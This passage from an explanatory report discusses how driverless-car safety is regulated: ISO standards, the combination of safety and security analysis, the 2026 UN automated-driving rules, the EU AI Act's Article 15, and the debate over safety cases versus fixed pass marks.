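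A security engineer would probably have the main computer sign each heartbeat with a secret key, so that the back-up can reject forgeries. The main computer sends 72,000 heartbeats an hour. If the back-up wrongly rejected one in 1,000, perhaps because of electrical noise, and these errors were independent, it would reject three in a row about once in 14,000 hours. The car would therefore stop needlessly almost as often as its main computer really fails. Waiting for five missed heartbeats instead of three would practically eliminate these false stops, but the car would travel another 1.4 metres before braking. A faulty update that gave the two computers different keys would be worse, because the back-up would reject every heartbeat.

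### What the standards cover

Several engineering standards deal with different parts of such a case. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Standard | Subject | A problem it covers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | The main computer burns out |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | Rain hides a stationary car from working sensors |
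| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | An intruder forges heartbeats |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The argument leaves out an overheating computer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training data for the path planner contain no roadworks |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily someone could control it. A driverless car rates poorly on control because nobody is at the wheel. The ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D. The target for level D is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

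If the loss of both computer and brakes is a level D hazard, the rate in the example is 100 times too high. Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show by trials alone that the back-up meets the target, so they usually add up the known failure rates of components instead. Software errors don't follow such rates, so the standard prescribes methods for developing and testing software.

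ISO 21448 fills a gap that is important for machine learning by covering hazards that arise when no component has failed. In the Tempe crash, no sensor or computer had broken, but the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Under the standard, engineers reduce the risk from known conditions that trigger such behaviour and search for unknown ones, though testing can never show that they have found them all.

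Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts start from what an attacker could damage, work out possible routes of attack and rate how feasible each one is. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to matters such as the choice of training data and changes in a model after release.

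### When safety and security analyses conflict

*A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (2015), by Siwar Kriaa and colleagues, distinguishes four relationships between safety and security measures. One may depend on the other, as the takeover depends on genuine heartbeats. They may reinforce each other, as when a record of network traffic helps to find both faults and intruders. They may be independent, or they may conflict. For example, rescuers need car doors to unlock after a crash, but a thief could exploit a system that unlocks them when it senses an impact.

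Safety and security analyses are hard to combine partly because engineers estimate likelihood differently in each. Safety engineers can multiply the failure rates of independent parts, but an attack nobody has tried has no known rate, so security engineers assess the time, skill and equipment it would take. An attack judged unlikely because it needs a month's work by an expert may become likely once someone publishes instructions.

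Georg Macher and colleagues proposed one way to connect safety and security analysis in *SAHARA* (2015). Their method rates security threats by the resources and knowledge an attacker needs and by the harm that could follow, then passes threats that could endanger people to the safety analysis. They demonstrated it on a car's battery management system. This shows that the method can work, but one example that its inventors chose doesn't show how many conflicts it would miss in a whole driverless car. The method also doesn't address safety changes that weaken security, such as a new safety function that gives an intruder another way in.

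Approval rules can preserve the separation between safety and security work. The new UN rules deal with automated driving, while UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 cover cybersecurity and software updates. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the new rules require cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life and are consistent with those two regulations. An authority could still receive a sound security file and a sound safety case even though neither the security team nor the safety team had examined who can send a heartbeat.

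### Two UN rules with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving that share most of their technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

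Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, and the depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes it as a draft. It becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or declares that it won't apply the regulation from that date, is not bound by it. The Straits Times also gives January 2027, but UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for No. 185.

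The Global Technical Regulation needed a consensus vote, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains, and has no such objection period. But it doesn't bind any manufacturer by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, and has to explain in writing if it decides it can't.

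National rules may therefore differ. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. The US regulator is updating voluntary guidance, and a document list on GlobalAutoRegs gives 31 July 2027 as the scheduled end of its comment period. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN rules as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

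### What the UN rules require of a fall-back

The rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from systems that don't. AUTOCRYPT explains that a system with a fallback user has to check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car has to reach a mitigated risk condition by itself, as a system without a fallback user always must.

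The regulation specifies when a car must reach that condition, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the car should end up stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. UN Regulation No. 157 is far more specific, with fixed times and braking limits for when the driver doesn't respond.

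The manufacturer's safety case therefore has to justify the choice of fall-back. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 change to the global regulation requires manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, for example by using redundancy or different kinds of component, or by removing some functions.

The draft was more definite about collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, quotes a requirement that the car remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over would have broken that rule. The Alliance objects that in many places help may take a long time to arrive.

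The rules on remote assistance are less settled. In October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested that the UN group consider new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The San Francisco power cut and the Wuhan stoppage had already shown why this matters.

### Stops in unsafe places

Manufacturers have to report when a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed to. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the rule's text did not require a report if the car stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way to its stop. The text also did not define an unsafe place.

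The adopted text probably still includes no duty to report unsafe stops. The late changes listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* include fall-back requirements and data recording, but no such duty. In September the United Kingdom still listed a car's obligations after an unsafe stop, including reporting, among the open questions.

Some of these stops would be reportable for other reasons, for instance if another vehicle hit the stationary car and injured someone. Manufacturers also have to report performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would define these as limitations or degradations that affect the system's ability to drive within its declared domain. An authority could argue that stopping on an elevated road fits this definition, though a manufacturer could reply that the car did what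 its approved safety case described.

This affects the evidence as well as enforcement. If companies report only failures to stop, regulators will have no record of the many completed stops they could use to learn which places are dangerous.

### Credible tests and continued monitoring

Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that their simulations are credible. A June amendment to the global regulation also requires them to document what each set of simulation tools covers and what its limits are. A company whose simulator leaves out glare would have to disclose this and find other evidence about low sun. This requirement addresses the problem of a consistently wrong simulator better than requiring more simulated runs would, provided the company knows what its simulator leaves out.

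The Alliance calls these requirements too prescriptive because in places they extend to the qualifications of the people who run the simulations. It also objects that they set no threshold for "sufficient" validation. Both complaints can be fair, because a rule can set detailed paperwork requirements without making clear how good the result has to be.

End-to-end systems make credible testing harder. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that it is difficult to see how such systems reach a decision, and raised problems with reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. If the vehicle in the example above used such a system, engineers might be unable to support the claim about a clear path separately from the claim about braking. Japan proposed identifying the problems before deciding whether such systems need their own rules.

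After a car goes on sale, its manufacturer must report critical events promptly and broader trends periodically. The car must also record data about its automated driving. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, wants US reports to include the distance driven, any use of remote assistance and every start of a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Alliance worries about too many reports. It says a threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and a minor knock to a sensor could make a driverless car need towing.

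Regulators also hope to detect danger before crashes happen. The European Commission presented a study of warning signs in 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large set of recorded human driving. When a randomly chosen crash was compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash as more dangerous 88.3 per cent of the time. The time left before a collision at current speeds did so 83.2 per cent of the time, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms based on such measures could still be false. Driverless cars may also crash in different ways from human drivers.

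### Article 15 and the route to vehicles

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the same properties in more general terms. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve redundancy and fail-safe plans. Systems that keep learning need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Where appropriate, security measures must address manipulated training data and adversarial examples.

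Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and gives no rule for cases where the properties conflict. If adversarial training makes a system more resistant to altered signs but less accurate on unaltered ones, the developer cannot tell from the article which version is appropriate.

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements also don't apply to cars directly. The Act's first annex lists the EU's two main vehicle approval laws among those whose products are exempt from most of its provisions. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those two laws for AI that serves as a safety component. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025) describes this as a duty to incorporate the requirements, but the Act's wording, "taken into account", is weaker.

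Under the original timetable, the high-risk classification would have applied to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Commission's 2025 proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The amending law has since entered into force, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. Article 15 affects carmakers only once the Commission puts its content into vehicle rules, so neither date is decisive for them.

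The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, already sets vehicle rules for some driverless services. It originally covered vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in automated car parks. It defined unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Like ISO 21448, it also treated missed and false detections as safety matters even when nothing is broken.

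### What a panel of experts added

The paper by Fernández Llorca and colleagues came from a study led by the Joint Research Centre. The study began with an online workshop where 21 academics from different disciplines each introduced a topic and answered questions about it. A smaller group then examined cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness in more depth, reviewing the state of research on testing in each area and identifying the main challenges. The group included specialists from a German road research institute and a former US accident investigator's firm.

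The group concluded that both driver assistance and automated driving need new test methods. It also found the term "safety component" legally problematic. EU machinery law defines a safety component as one the product doesn't need in order to function, such as an emergency stop on a lathe, but in a driverless car almost everything that matters for safety is also needed for driving. The AI Act's broader definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, which would arguably cover the AI in every layer of the autonomy stack. The group asked for a clear decision on which systems count, since an average car has more than 30,000 parts.

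Expert judgement is well suited to finding such gaps, which no crash record would reveal, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often a system fails or how much improving one property worsens another. The workshop's participants were all academics, and the study's description of its method includes no vote or scoring, so readers can't tell how widely they agreed. The study also builds on earlier analyses published by the same organisation, so it is less independent as confirmation of them.

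### Safety cases or pass marks

The new UN rules rely more on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also contrasts the safety case with a single performance measure.

The main argument for safety cases is that no list of tests can cover every street, failure and type of vehicle. Developers can also tune a car to a fixed test, and a test written for today's cars may not suit next year's. A safety case can cover rare failures and the reasons for choosing one fallback over another. Consumer Reports adds that requiring both a safety management system and a safety case for each driving feature helps keep claims valid as software changes.

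The US system lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become an unreviewed statement by the company that its car is safe. Consumer Reports also wants vehicles to meet the existing federal safety standards.

The Alliance supports the global regulation overall but doubts that a safety case can serve as a US safety standard, which by law must be objective and measurable. It argues that regulating a company's internal process sets no minimum level of safety, and that outside review still depends on personal judgement. The Alliance is right that two competent reviewers could disagree about a car stopped in its lane. A fixed test can't settle that disagreement, but it can give both reviewers the same measurement of stopping distance.

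Both organisations criticise the rule that a system must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", which they think is not measurable as written. The rule also sets a different benchmark from the average human crash rate in Waymo's comparisons, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Guidance proposals on GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose between several ways of showing that they meet the rule, with none presumed better. A company could compare its car with a model of an attentive driver or set standards for particular kinds of behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore both meet the rule with results that are not comparable.

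The draft also required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" (ADS means automated driving system), a standard no real car could meet. The Alliance would instead require the absence of unreasonable risk. That is more realistic, but it leaves people to judge which risks are reasonable.

The judgement behind a safety case can be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers they were supposed to find.

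Fixed tests and safety cases can be combined. In the example of the lost computer, an authority could require every car to stop within 27 metres in repeated power-cut trials, and publish the results. It could leave the choice of stopping place to the safety case, and have an independent reviewer look for ways the claim might be false, including a forged heartbeat. The review would require enough expertise, and the Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems in complex traffic.
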